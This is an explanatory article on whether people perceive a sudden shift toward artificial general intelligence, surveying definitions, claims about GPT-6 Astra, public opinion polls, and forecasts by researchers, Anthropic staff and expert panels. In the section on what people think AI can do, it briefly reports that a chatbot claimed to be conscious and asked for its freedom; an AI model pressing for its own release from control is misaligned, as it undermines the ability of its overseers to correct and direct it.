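# Whether people perceive a sudden shift toward artificial general intelligence

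## What counts as AGI, and what a sudden shift would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task, such as playing chess. Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition of AGI or a test for it, but claims that AI has or has not reached it are now common. The impression that AI came close to AGI very quickly is also common. Whether that impression is right depends on what the systems can do, who is judging them, and what that person means by AGI.

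The phrase "artificial general intelligence" was coined twice, independently. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on military technology for systems that would rival the human brain and could be used wherever an operation needed human intelligence, but hardly anyone noticed. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested the same phrase for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel without knowing of Gubrud's paper, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). The people around the book wanted a name that would distinguish their aim from chess programs and spam filters, which by then were also called "artificial intelligence", according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu.

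### Three families of definition

Some definitions compare a system with people across the whole range of mental tasks. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide human thinking into ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning, learning and social cognition, and hold that an AGI should be able to match people on them. For each faculty, testers would give a range of tasks that were not in the system's training data to both the system and a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. They would then calculate what share of those adults the system beats on each faculty. A system with a marked weakness in even one faculty would probably be unable to do some real-world things that most people can do. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), reduce a similar comparison to a single score.

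Other definitions are based on work. The 2018 Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such definitions are appealing because people already measure and pay for work. But some things that take intelligence have no clear price, and a system can displace workers because it is cheap, even if it does not think like them. And if AGI must replace labour, a system that could do the work but that regulators keep off the market would not yet count.

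A third approach grades systems instead of drawing a single line for AGI. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates them on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. To earn a grade as a general system, a system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but it doesn't need a robot body. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at "Emerging AGI". They thought "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached, came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI.

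*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized *Levels of AGI* for classifying systems only as narrow or general, and that they proposed five levels of generality instead.

All of these definitions measure AI against people, but that standard is less fixed than it sounds. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that "human-level" has no fixed meaning because there is no standard human, list of tasks, or allowance of time and tools. The two DeepMind papers use different comparison groups, and the choice can change the result. Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with adults in general, while Morris and colleagues would compare it only with adults who have the skill in question. A system could easily beat the median adult at contract law, since most adults know very little of it, and still lose to the median lawyer.

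### One system, several verdicts

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at the time). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both spoke of AGI as having arrived. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither named a definition or a test. Their listeners could therefore apply any definition they liked, and whether AGI has arrived depends a good deal on the definition.

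If generality alone is enough for AGI, Astra qualifies, and so did much weaker models years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google takes this view in George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He says the first large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, were barely articulate but already general, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Astra can also qualify at the low end of a graded scale. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester judged that Astra met the lowest of the firm's four stages.

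By the work-based definition, however, AGI does not seem to have arrived. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that staff at their research group, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, averaging 65%. One small office is a limited sample of the economy, but a system that outperformed people at most valuable work should score higher there. Even a much higher score would leave room for doubt. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, examined three other tests of paid digital work and concluded that the tasks were too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could take over whole occupations.

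AI has come closest to meeting the definition used by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that counts a system as AGI if it can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems) is called ARC-AGI-3. It consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. In the second set-up, it also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals, unlike much of life.

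Nobody can yet judge AI systems on the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, did the same kind of exercise with a claim instead of a system. The claim was that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed under a definition based on task performance alone. It failed under definitions based on graded levels, a battery of psychological tests, and learning efficiency, and the result under the economic definition was unclear. A single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. It still shows that two people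 can agree on everything a system did and disagree about whether it is AGI.

### Abilities, beliefs and the line

Someone who says of a new model that "it feels like AGI" may be making any of three claims. The first is that AI systems can now do much that they could not do shortly before. The second is that there has been a "perceived shift", meaning that observers quickly changed their minds about what AI can do, whether or not its abilities changed as quickly. The third is that AI has crossed the threshold to AGI, which no one can check without first defining AGI.

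Each claim needs its own evidence. Showing that abilities jumped requires testing older and newer systems on the same tasks. Showing that beliefs jumped requires asking comparable people the same question at different dates. Showing that a system crossed the line into AGI requires a definition with a pass mark and a result to compare with it.

These three things don't always happen together. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text with an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to tell which is which. For decades it was the best-known line for AI to cross. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the test in 2025, but few people seem to have changed their minds, and the result "barely made the news", according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Astra is an example of a jump in ability without a line being crossed.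 ARC Prize called it "a noticeable step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but declined in the same post to call the model AGI.

People's beliefs about AI can also shift suddenly without a sudden change in the technology. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 and tries one again in late 2026 sees three years of progress at once. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 could mislead people in a similar way. An observer who heard 62.7% one week and 99.9% the next might think the model had improved sharply, when only the software around it differed.

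### The AI effect, and the case that the test was poor

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that when a machine gains an ability that once seemed uniquely human, people protect their own special status by downgrading the ability to something mechanical. Chess is the standard example. People treated it as a stand-in for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which, according to Scientific American, it mattered much less in discussions of intelligence. If the effect is strong, people will raise their standard for AGI as AI approaches it, and they will be slow to say that anything has changed.

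The old tests may have been poor measures of general intelligence. Deep Blue played chess better than almost every human and could do nothing else, so perhaps people learned that chess does not require general intelligence. Morris and colleagues think the Turing test is a poor measure too, because in practice it often measures how easy people are to fool. On that view, dropping the test is an overdue correction rather than an unfair change of standard.

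The two look much the same from outside. In both cases, people treated a task as a mark of intelligence, a machine did it, and they stopped treating it that way. Timing helps to tell them apart. ARC Prize had stated when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so its caution about Astra was not an excuse made up afterward. Forrester stuck to a definition it had published thirteen months earlier. Both kept to their earlier standards and still reached opposite verdicts, so consistency alone will not produce agreement.

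Definitions of AGI also change for reasons unrelated to human pride. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the term through a partnership contract under which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI reached AGI. The Charter supplied the definition, which was loose for a contract. In late 2024 journalists reported that the two companies had tied AGI to systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies gave a panel of independent experts the job of deciding whether AGI had been reached, and in April 2026 new terms made the question irrelevant to the deal. Everyday usage has changed too. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean something far beyond human ability, or a conscious machine.

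### Uneven ability

Even with a definition of AGI, it is hard to set a single threshold, because AI systems do some hard tasks well and fail some easy ones. Researchers often call this pattern jaggedness. It was already clear in 2023, when Morris and colleagues rated chatbots "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics.

Suppose a system outscores 90% of people on six of the ten faculties and only 20% of people on the other four. It passes a rule that requires beating the median person on most faculties. It also passes a rule based on its average percentile, which is 62. The same system fails any rule that requires at least median performance on every faculty.

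A definition of AGI also has to set how reliable the system must be. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 can work independently for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is enough, but only for about 70 minutes if the rate must be 80%. Researchers call this limit a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a system completes at a set success rate. The longer figure may matter to someone who wants a brilliant assistant and is willing to check its work, but someone who wants to replace an employee will care about the shorter one. The same article describes an AI system that ran a San Francisco shop by itself. The system fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without question and lost $62,000 in four months.

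Human abilities are uneven too, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) even denies that human intelligence is general at all. AI's unevenness stands out because its gaps fall where people do not expect them. As a result, there may never be a recognisable day on which AGI arrives. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time". The essay *agi (disambiguation)* predicts that a company will declare AGI, people will argue online about whether it counts, and the world will look much as it did the day before.

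### AI in late 2026, and who is judging it

The best models of late 2026 are very strong at mathematics and software but less consistent at ordinary jobs. Astra scores 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, as relayed by the AGI Society, a stronger, unreleased model generated the proposed proof, and Astra then helped to formalize and verify it. Coding agents, which write, run and correct software over many steps with little supervision, are widely used. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of a set of real paid freelance projects to a professional standard. That is low, but the best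 system completed only 2.5% when the test first came out.

Different groups see different parts of AI progress. The general public may know AI mainly from a chatbot and the news. People who use it at work know how it handles their own tasks, but often know little about how it handles other people's. Researchers and laboratory staff may see models months before release, though many also have a professional or financial stake in the answer. Forecasters put dates and probabilities on milestones, which others can at least check afterwards. Policymakers mostly depend on what the other groups tell them, and may have to act before those groups agree.

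## Polls of the general public

If public belief had changed suddenly, more people should say that human-level AI already exists when pollsters repeat the same question. Pollsters have seldom repeated one. In the clearest case, the share of Americans and Britons who thought an AI as smart as a human already existed hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, while use of ChatGPT grew fast. The main figure from 2026 is higher, but it comes from a different question. Some years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about a fifth of Britons already thought robots had overtaken human intelligence.

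### The share who say "already"

Most of the figures come from two firms. One is YouGov, which runs large online panels. Some years before ChatGPT, it polled Britons about robots for the trade union Community and the Fabian Society, a think tank. It also runs a twice-yearly British tracker, *How intelligent Brits think robots are*, with about 2,000 adults in each wave. TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023) gives the tracker's results as of October 2023: 50% thought robots would become more intelligent than people in the future, 19% thought they never would, and 18% did not know. That leaves at most 13% who could have said robots were already more intelligent than people.

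The other firm, a research consultancy called Public First, asked about human-level AI in March 2023. Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023) published the American results in *What does the public think about AI?*, and Dupont, Wride and Ali (2023) published the British results under the same title. Public First repeated both polls in 2024. In July 2026, YouGov asked Americans whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person.

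| Date | People polled | What they agreed had already happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some years before ChatGPT | Britons | Robots have overtaken human intelligence | 21% |
| March 2023 | 2,052 US adults | An AI "as smart as a human" exists | 28% |
| March 2023 | 2,003 UK adults | An AI "as smart as a human" exists | 21% |
| October 2023 | About 2,000 British adults | Robots have higher intelligence than humans | 13% at most |
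| 2024 | US adults | An AI "as smart as a human" exists | 28% |
| 2024 | UK adults | An AI "as smart as a human" exists | 20% |
| July 2026 | 1,110 US adult citizens | AI thinks better than the average person | 33% |

The Public First polls are the best evidence here, because the firm asked the same question in the United States and Britain a year apart. It asked when an AI, "either a computer program or a robot", was likely to be as smart as a human, and respondents could answer that this had already happened. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) found that 55% of Americans expected such an AI by the end of the 2030s or thought it already existed, compared with 56% the year before. In Britain, they found 47%, compared with 49% the year before.

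Over the same year, the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT more than once rose from 20% to 35%, and in Britain it rose from 19% to 43%. If trying a chatbot were enough to convince large numbers of people that human-level AI had arrived, the effect should have appeared in those twelve months. But opposite changes of opinion can cancel out in the totals. Some people may have been amazed by ChatGPT, while others who had imagined something more impressive became more doubtful after trying it. To find out, a pollster would have to interview the same people twice.

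For the American figure in 2023, the report's summary gives 28%, but a later passage gives 21%, in a sentence that also appears word for word in the British report. The 21% is almost certainly the British result, left in by mistake. In 2024 Dupont and colleagues gave 28% and wrote of "remarkable consistency" with the year before, which supports the higher figure for 2023. Using 21% instead would show a seven-point rise in the American figure that probably never happened.

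The British figures seem to show a fall in the belief that robots are already more intelligent than humans, from 21% before ChatGPT to at most 13% in the year after its launch. A fall would be surprising after ChatGPT, and the wording may explain it. The American version of the tracker offers the statement "most robots have already developed higher levels of intelligence than humans". If the British version uses the same statement, someone who believes the best chatbots are more intelligent than any human could still choose another answer, because most robots do jobs like welding car parts or vacuuming floors.

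That wording also limits the longest series, YouGov's tracker of American opinion on robots. Our World in Data (2026), in *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*, lists YouGov's American trackers among the few sources of comparable long-run data on opinion about AI. The robot tracker began in January 2021 and had eleven waves up to 31 December 2025, each with 1,001 to 1,085 adults (Our World in Data, *Robot intelligence survey*, 2026). Our World in Data had no later waves as of September 2026, so the series cannot show how Americans reacted to that year's models.

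### What people meant before ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, 21% of Britons polled said robots were already ahead of people. They can hardly have been thinking of systems like today's chatbots, which makes it harder to read these polls as a judgment on recent AI. Another 38% expected robots to overtake people eventually, and only 20% thought they never would. Younger people were more likely to say robots were already ahead, at 26% compared with 18% of those aged 55 and over.

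YouGov also asked what counts as a robot, and the answers help explain the result. Among respondents, 61% counted machines such as driverless cars and automatic vacuum cleaners, 49% counted assistants such as Alexa and Siri, 23% counted devices such as GPS units, and 22% counted things such as self-checkout machines and cash machines. A GPS unit plans routes better than almost anyone, so if a person calls it a robot and takes intelligence to mean quick and accurate calculation, robots surpassed human intelligence long ago.

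Other polls have also found that many people think machines are already more intelligent than humans. According to an undated article, *How comfortable are you working with a robot?*, YouGov found that a third of residents of the United Arab Emirates thought robots had overtaken humans in intelligence, including 39% of those aged 18 to 29. Tellwut, a website that hosts opinion polls, cites a YouGov survey in which 30% of Americans said that computers were already more intelligent than people. Both reports are second-hand and undated, so they cannot show whether opinion has changed over time. They do suggest that a quarter or a third of people will say that several kinds of machine are already more intelligent than humans.

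Little is known about most other countries. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, draws mainly on evidence from North America and Europe. GovAI warns against applying the findings elsewhere because attitudes can differ a good deal between cultures.

If 25% of respondents say "already" in a poll taken after a famous AI result, they may not be reacting to that result. A similar share might have given the same answer a month or ten years earlier.

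By 2023 people had chatbots to judge, but they disagreed about what would make an AI as intelligent as a human. Public First asked people which abilities would put an AI on that level. Among Americans, 47% chose holding a conversation, 43% chose being creative, and 40% chose discovering a new scientific idea. In Britain the most common answer was feeling emotions, at 49%, just ahead of conversation at 46%. Someone who required only conversation could have decided in March 2023 that ChatGPT had already reached human level, while someone who required emotions might not accept even an AI that outperformed every living scientist. Some respondents, 12% of Americans and 13% of Britons, said that no AI could ever be as smart as a human.

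People who said that an AI "as smart as a human" already existed did not always say that AI could do what humans do. In the British poll, 21% said that such an AI existed, but only 15% said AI could provide therapy or counselling at a human level. At least 6% of the sample, more than a quarter of those who said "already", therefore did not select that skill. Some of them may still have believed AI had it, because the skills were presented as a tick-list and people often fail to tick everything they believe.

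Dupont and colleagues describe the 28% as people who think "human level artificial general intelligence" has arrived. The question, as the firm printed it in 2024, does not contain that term, which many respondents might not have recognised. That year the firm showed Americans a list of AI-related terms and found very low awareness of them. Only 32% felt confident that they could explain how modern AI models work, and 44% had not known that leading AI laboratories were trying to build a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than any human. A headline that 28% of Americans think AGI is here would attribute to many of them an opinion on an idea they may never have heard of.

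### Why the figures do not form one trend

The polls that found 21%, 28% and 33% asked different questions, so they don't show that public belief rose steadily from before ChatGPT to 2026. The 21% figure comes from Britons who were asked about robots. The 28% are Americans who think an AI as smart as a human exists somewhere, while the 33% are Americans who say AI is better at thinking than the average person, which is a stronger claim than being equal.

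Another 25% in the July 2026 poll said that AI and the average person are about the same, so 58% thought AI at least equal. Belief in human-level AI might have doubled since 2024, when the figure was 28%, but the two questions are too different to show it. The 2024 poll asked for a date, with "already" as one of many possible answers. The 2026 poll offered only "better", "worse", "the same" and not being sure, which gave anybody vaguely impressed by AI an easy way to say so.

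A slightly closer comparison comes from another question Public First asked in 2023, about which animal most nearly matched the most advanced AI of the time in intelligence. A human adult was the most popular choice of animal, with 29% in the United States and 27% in Britain, while 10% in each country chose a dog. The 2026 figure of 58% is so much higher that opinion may well have changed. But "don't know" was the most common answer in 2023, and an unknown number of the people who gave it would have leaned towards "about the same" if the question had invited them to.

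Even within a single country, wording can change the answer substantially. In October 2025 YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo, and 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would keep getting better but "never surpass human intelligence", according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. In YouGov's *Emerging Technology* (2024), only 15% of Americans said that computers would never become more intelligent than people. The gap probably arose because many people will call a reasonable-sounding prediction "likely" when a pollster presents it by itself, even though they would choose something else from a list. The number of doubters is unlikely to have quadrupled in eighteen months of rapid progress.

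Other questions mix the present with the future. YouGov's *How likely do you think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will* (2023) asked 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023 how likely it was that AI would "eventually become more intelligent than people". A later YouGov questionnaire with the same question has "It already is" as its first answer. People who pick that answer are describing the present, while everyone else is making a forecast, so adding all the positive answers together gives a figure that measures neither beliefs about current AI nor expectations about future AI.

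Before ChatGPT launched, many Americans already expected something like AGI fairly soon, even when given a precise definition. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* asked Americans about machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person does them today. Respondents put the chance of such machines arriving within ten years at 54%. This left less room for a dramatic change of mind, at least about dates, than ChatGPT's launch might suggest.

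The July 2026 poll also shows that people's feelings about other people affect how they judge AI. AI had a 4-point lead over the average person, meaning that the share of Americans who called it better at thinking was 4 points higher than the share who called it worse. Its lead was 13 points over Democrats and 15 points over Republicans. Although Democrats and Republicans make up a large part of the public, both came out further behind AI than the average American did because supporters of each party judged the other side far more harshly. Individual politicians did worse still, with 52% saying AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 51% saying it thinks better than Joe Biden. These comparisons are therefore unreliable as estimates of what AI can do.

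Sampling also matters, though less than wording. The July 2026 poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the shares who said "better" (33%) and "worse" (29%) are too close to show which view is more common. YouGov draws its respondents from people who have signed up to take surveys online, then weights the answers to match the population by age, education, past vote and other traits. People who join an online panel may be more at ease with technology than people who do not, and weighting cannot fully correct for this.

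All of these polls also came before the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

### Is AI moving faster than people expected?

People can be surprised by how fast AI is developing without thinking it has reached human level, and pollsters have asked about the two separately. Public First asked whether AI was developing faster than, slower than, or about as fast as people had expected. The share answering "faster" rose from 42% in March 2023 to 51% in 2024 in the United States, and from 38% to 54% in Britain. Both increases are larger than chance would normally produce in samples the size of the 2023 ones.

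Over that year, many more people came to feel that AI was advancing faster than they had expected, while the share who thought it had reached human intelligence stayed the same. People perceived a shift in the pace of AI progress, but their surprise does not mean they think AGI has arrived.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 American adults by telephone in March 2026. It asked whether AI development was moving faster than people had expected, not as fast, or about as fast. Again 51% said faster, while 38% said about as fast and 8% said not as fast. The wording is close enough to Public First's for a rough comparison, but Public First surveyed people online, while Quinnipiac's interviewers called randomly chosen landlines and mobile phones.

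This difference probably affects how many people avoid answering. In the 2023 American poll, 17% gave none of the three answers. Quinnipiac's interviewers did not offer "don't know" as an option, and only 4% said it anyway. Among people who did give one of the three answers, the share choosing "faster" was nearly the same in both years, at 51% in 2023 and 53% in 2026. Most of the apparent rise from 42% to 51% could therefore come from how the pollsters handled people with no opinion. The rise from 2023 to 2024 is harder to dismiss, because Public First ran both polls.

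There is no figure for 2025. Quinnipiac University polled Americans about AI in April of that year but did not ask about pace. In May 2026, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked only how people felt about the pace of AI, and 71% said it was too fast. *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that 51% of respondents to the Economist poll also found AI faster than expected. That number matches Quinnipiac's result from March, and Çelebi seems to have merged the two polls, which makes one finding look like two independent ones. The two questions measure different things, since people can think AI is moving too fast even if they expected its speed, or be surprised by its speed and want it to move faster.

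In 2026, three years after ChatGPT, half of the public was still surprised by how fast AI was progressing, and it is unclear why. People may have raised their expectations after ChatGPT, and progress may have exceeded those too. Or they may never have had definite expectations, and "faster than I expected" may just mean that AI feels fast. The polls fit both explanations because Public First and Quinnipiac did not report what people had expected beforehand.

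Ignorance of AI does not seem to be why people answered "faster". In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% of people with a four-year degree gave that answer, as did 50% of people without one. The figure was 54% for both the youngest adults and baby boomers, and 56% for women compared with 45% for men. Public First also found little difference by age in 2023.

### What people think AI can do

Asking about particular abilities avoids some of the problems with the word "intelligence". In July 2026 YouGov asked Americans to compare AI with people on three kinds of question. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better and 18% said it was worse. The public was nearly split on complex reasoning, where 33% said AI was better and 28% said it was worse. On creativity, 25% said AI was better and 37% said it was worse.

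In the same poll, Americans rated AI well above a toddler, a primary school pupil and a high school student, with leads of 45, 40 and 27 points. They rated it about level with the average computer programmer and the average college professor, with leads of 2 points and 1 point. It is odd that they put AI level with a professor but only slightly ahead of the average person. Many people probably think of AI as about as clever as an adult, and do not adjust that impression much for which adult the pollster names.

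In 2023, people often underestimated what AI could already do. Public First asked Americans and Britons which tasks on a list AI could already do at a human level. Only 54% of Americans and 66% of Britons chose chess, although Deep Blue had beaten the world champion in 1997. Among Americans, 40% chose recognising handwriting, 38% writing computer programs, and 36% making paintings. In Britain, 27% chose inventing a new funny joke.

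Some of that must come from the format. Dupont and colleagues say in a footnote that lists of this kind push the numbers down, because people do not always select everything they agree with. The result therefore does not mean that 46% of Americans thought computers were bad at chess. Still, the list may be a fair guide to which abilities came to mind easily, and the emotional and creative ones did not.

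People were also unaware of things that AI systems had reportedly already done. The firm described several events and asked how surprised people would be to read about them in the next five years. 57% of Americans said they would not be surprised by a photorealistic film or television scene made entirely by AI. They would be most surprised by a chatbot claiming to be conscious and asking for its freedom, which a chatbot had reportedly already done, according to Dupont and colleagues.

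A year later Americans and Britons thought AI models were best at mathematics and weakest at sounding sympathetic. They also thought AI had a perfect memory and doubted its common sense. Dupont and colleagues pointed out that nearly the reverse was true of the language models of 2024, which were fluent and could sound caring but made elementary mistakes in arithmetic. People seem to have based their picture of AI on ordinary computers. By late 2026 the best models had become extremely good at mathematics, so the same belief would now be correct. A pollster who found it today could easily conclude that the public had been following the news, but many people may simply have kept their old assumption.

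In YouGov's 2025 poll *Artificial Intelligence*, 57% of Americans expected AI to be better than professionals at translating languages in ten years. For predicting the weather, 48% expected this, compared with 44% for creating software and 32% for diagnosing medical conditions.

People who use AI a lot think more highly of it. In the July 2026 poll, they were more likely than people who rarely or never use it to say that AI beats humans on each of facts, complex reasoning and creativity. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 43% of Americans who used AI tools very often thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, compared with 11% of those who never used such tools.

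Using AI may improve people's opinion of it by showing them abilities they had not known about, or people who already think well of AI may be the ones who keep using it. Party affiliation could also play a role, since Republicans were more likely than Democrats both to use AI and to rate it above most of the public figures on YouGov's list. Polls taken on a single date cannot separate these explanations.

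Americans did not feel better informed about AI as more of them used it for research. The share who used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). Over the same period, the share who felt they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI barely changed, from 47% to 45%.

If using AI raises people's opinion of it, public estimates of AI will keep rising as long as new people start using it, even in months when the systems do not improve. In March 2026, about 27% of Americans still said they had never used an AI tool.

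## Surveys of researchers, laboratory staff and forecasters

If AI's abilities had suddenly improved, the people who build, study or forecast AI should have noticed before the public did. Their expectations have moved toward earlier dates, mostly by modest amounts. A large panel of experts and forecasters answered the same question in mid-2025 and spring 2026, and their views changed only slightly. A small group that specialises in forecasting AI changed its views much more sharply in November 2026.

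### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own employees mostly the same questions about AI. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed about the next few years. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the adults and 91% of the employees expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

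*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, describes how the surveys worked. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed the public online from 11 to 23 August, and Anthropic polled staff in all its departments from 9 to 12 August. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery. Respondents were to consider only what was technically possible, regardless of whether any company would use AI that way.

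The groups were further apart on their own jobs. On average, Americans with jobs expected AI to be able to do the work that takes up 28% of their hours by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. But the two groups do very different work, so the gap doesn't only reflect different beliefs about AI. A programmer and a roofer could agree on how good AI will be in 2030 and still give very different answers. The Nobel question is a better comparison because both groups were judging the same thing.

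Some of the difference on that question comes from how Anthropic counted the answers. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left them out. If the Nobel question was typical, about 31% to 34% of all the adults surveyed said they expected such a discovery by 2030. Employees had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question. The public sample, like YouGov's, was an online panel, so it missed adults who don't use the internet. None of this could plausibly account for the full 52-point gap.

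Sacher and colleagues also entered each person's answers into Anthropic's model of the economy. The median adult's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median Anthropic employee's implied 17.1%. No respondent gave these figures, and many might have rejected them if asked directly. Most of the gap came from different beliefs about how much time AI saves. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said a task took at most a quarter of the usual time with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff.

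The two groups seem to reason similarly about the labour market. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

Anthropic's staff survey was a single poll, so it cannot show whether employees changed their minds. Morning Consult polled the public twice, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the two polls. The second poll, from 17 to 24 September, put the same questions to 7,613 adults. Park reports that the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%. A five-point rise is larger than chance would normally produce in samples this big, but this answer changed the most, and the largest of many changes is usually partly due to chance. The growth rate implied by the median adult's answers rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%. Any effect of Astra's release on public expectations was therefore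 small.

### Dates for human-level AI

The longest record of researchers' forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project that since 2016 has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when machines, without help, will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. In the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047.

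ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, and the forecast moved thirteen years earlier in a little over a year. This is probably the best evidence that researchers as a group ever revised their expectations suddenly. But most of the respondents were different people each time, and their answers depended heavily on wording. In the same 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when every occupation, rather than every task, would become fully automatable. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for tasks, although occupations consist of tasks. That forecast had also moved earlier, from 2164 the year before. The shift toward earlier dates therefore seems real, but neither 2023 forecast is a very reliable estimate of when AGI will arrive.

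In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. About three quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was only about current approaches, so a researcher could give that answer and still expect another method to succeed within five years. People nevertheless often cite the result as evidence that researchers think AGI is far off.

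The most careful recent estimates of when AGI will arrive come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from a survey held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

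Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that condition, experts gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% to remove the condition gives 40% and 60%, so the chance reaches 50% later, around 2057.

The institute asked LEAP's panelists when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, so they were predicting an opinion. If experts raise their standards as AI improves, as the AI effect implies, their agreement could come years after a system first meets the written definition. Questions about what other panelists will think are also easy to misread. The institute revised its first LEAP report after readers pointed out an error involving such a question, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

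The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for the scenario "AI 2027", gives much earlier dates. In its November 2026 update, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless development was deliberately and substantially slowed. The table compares these forecasts.

| Respondents | Year | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
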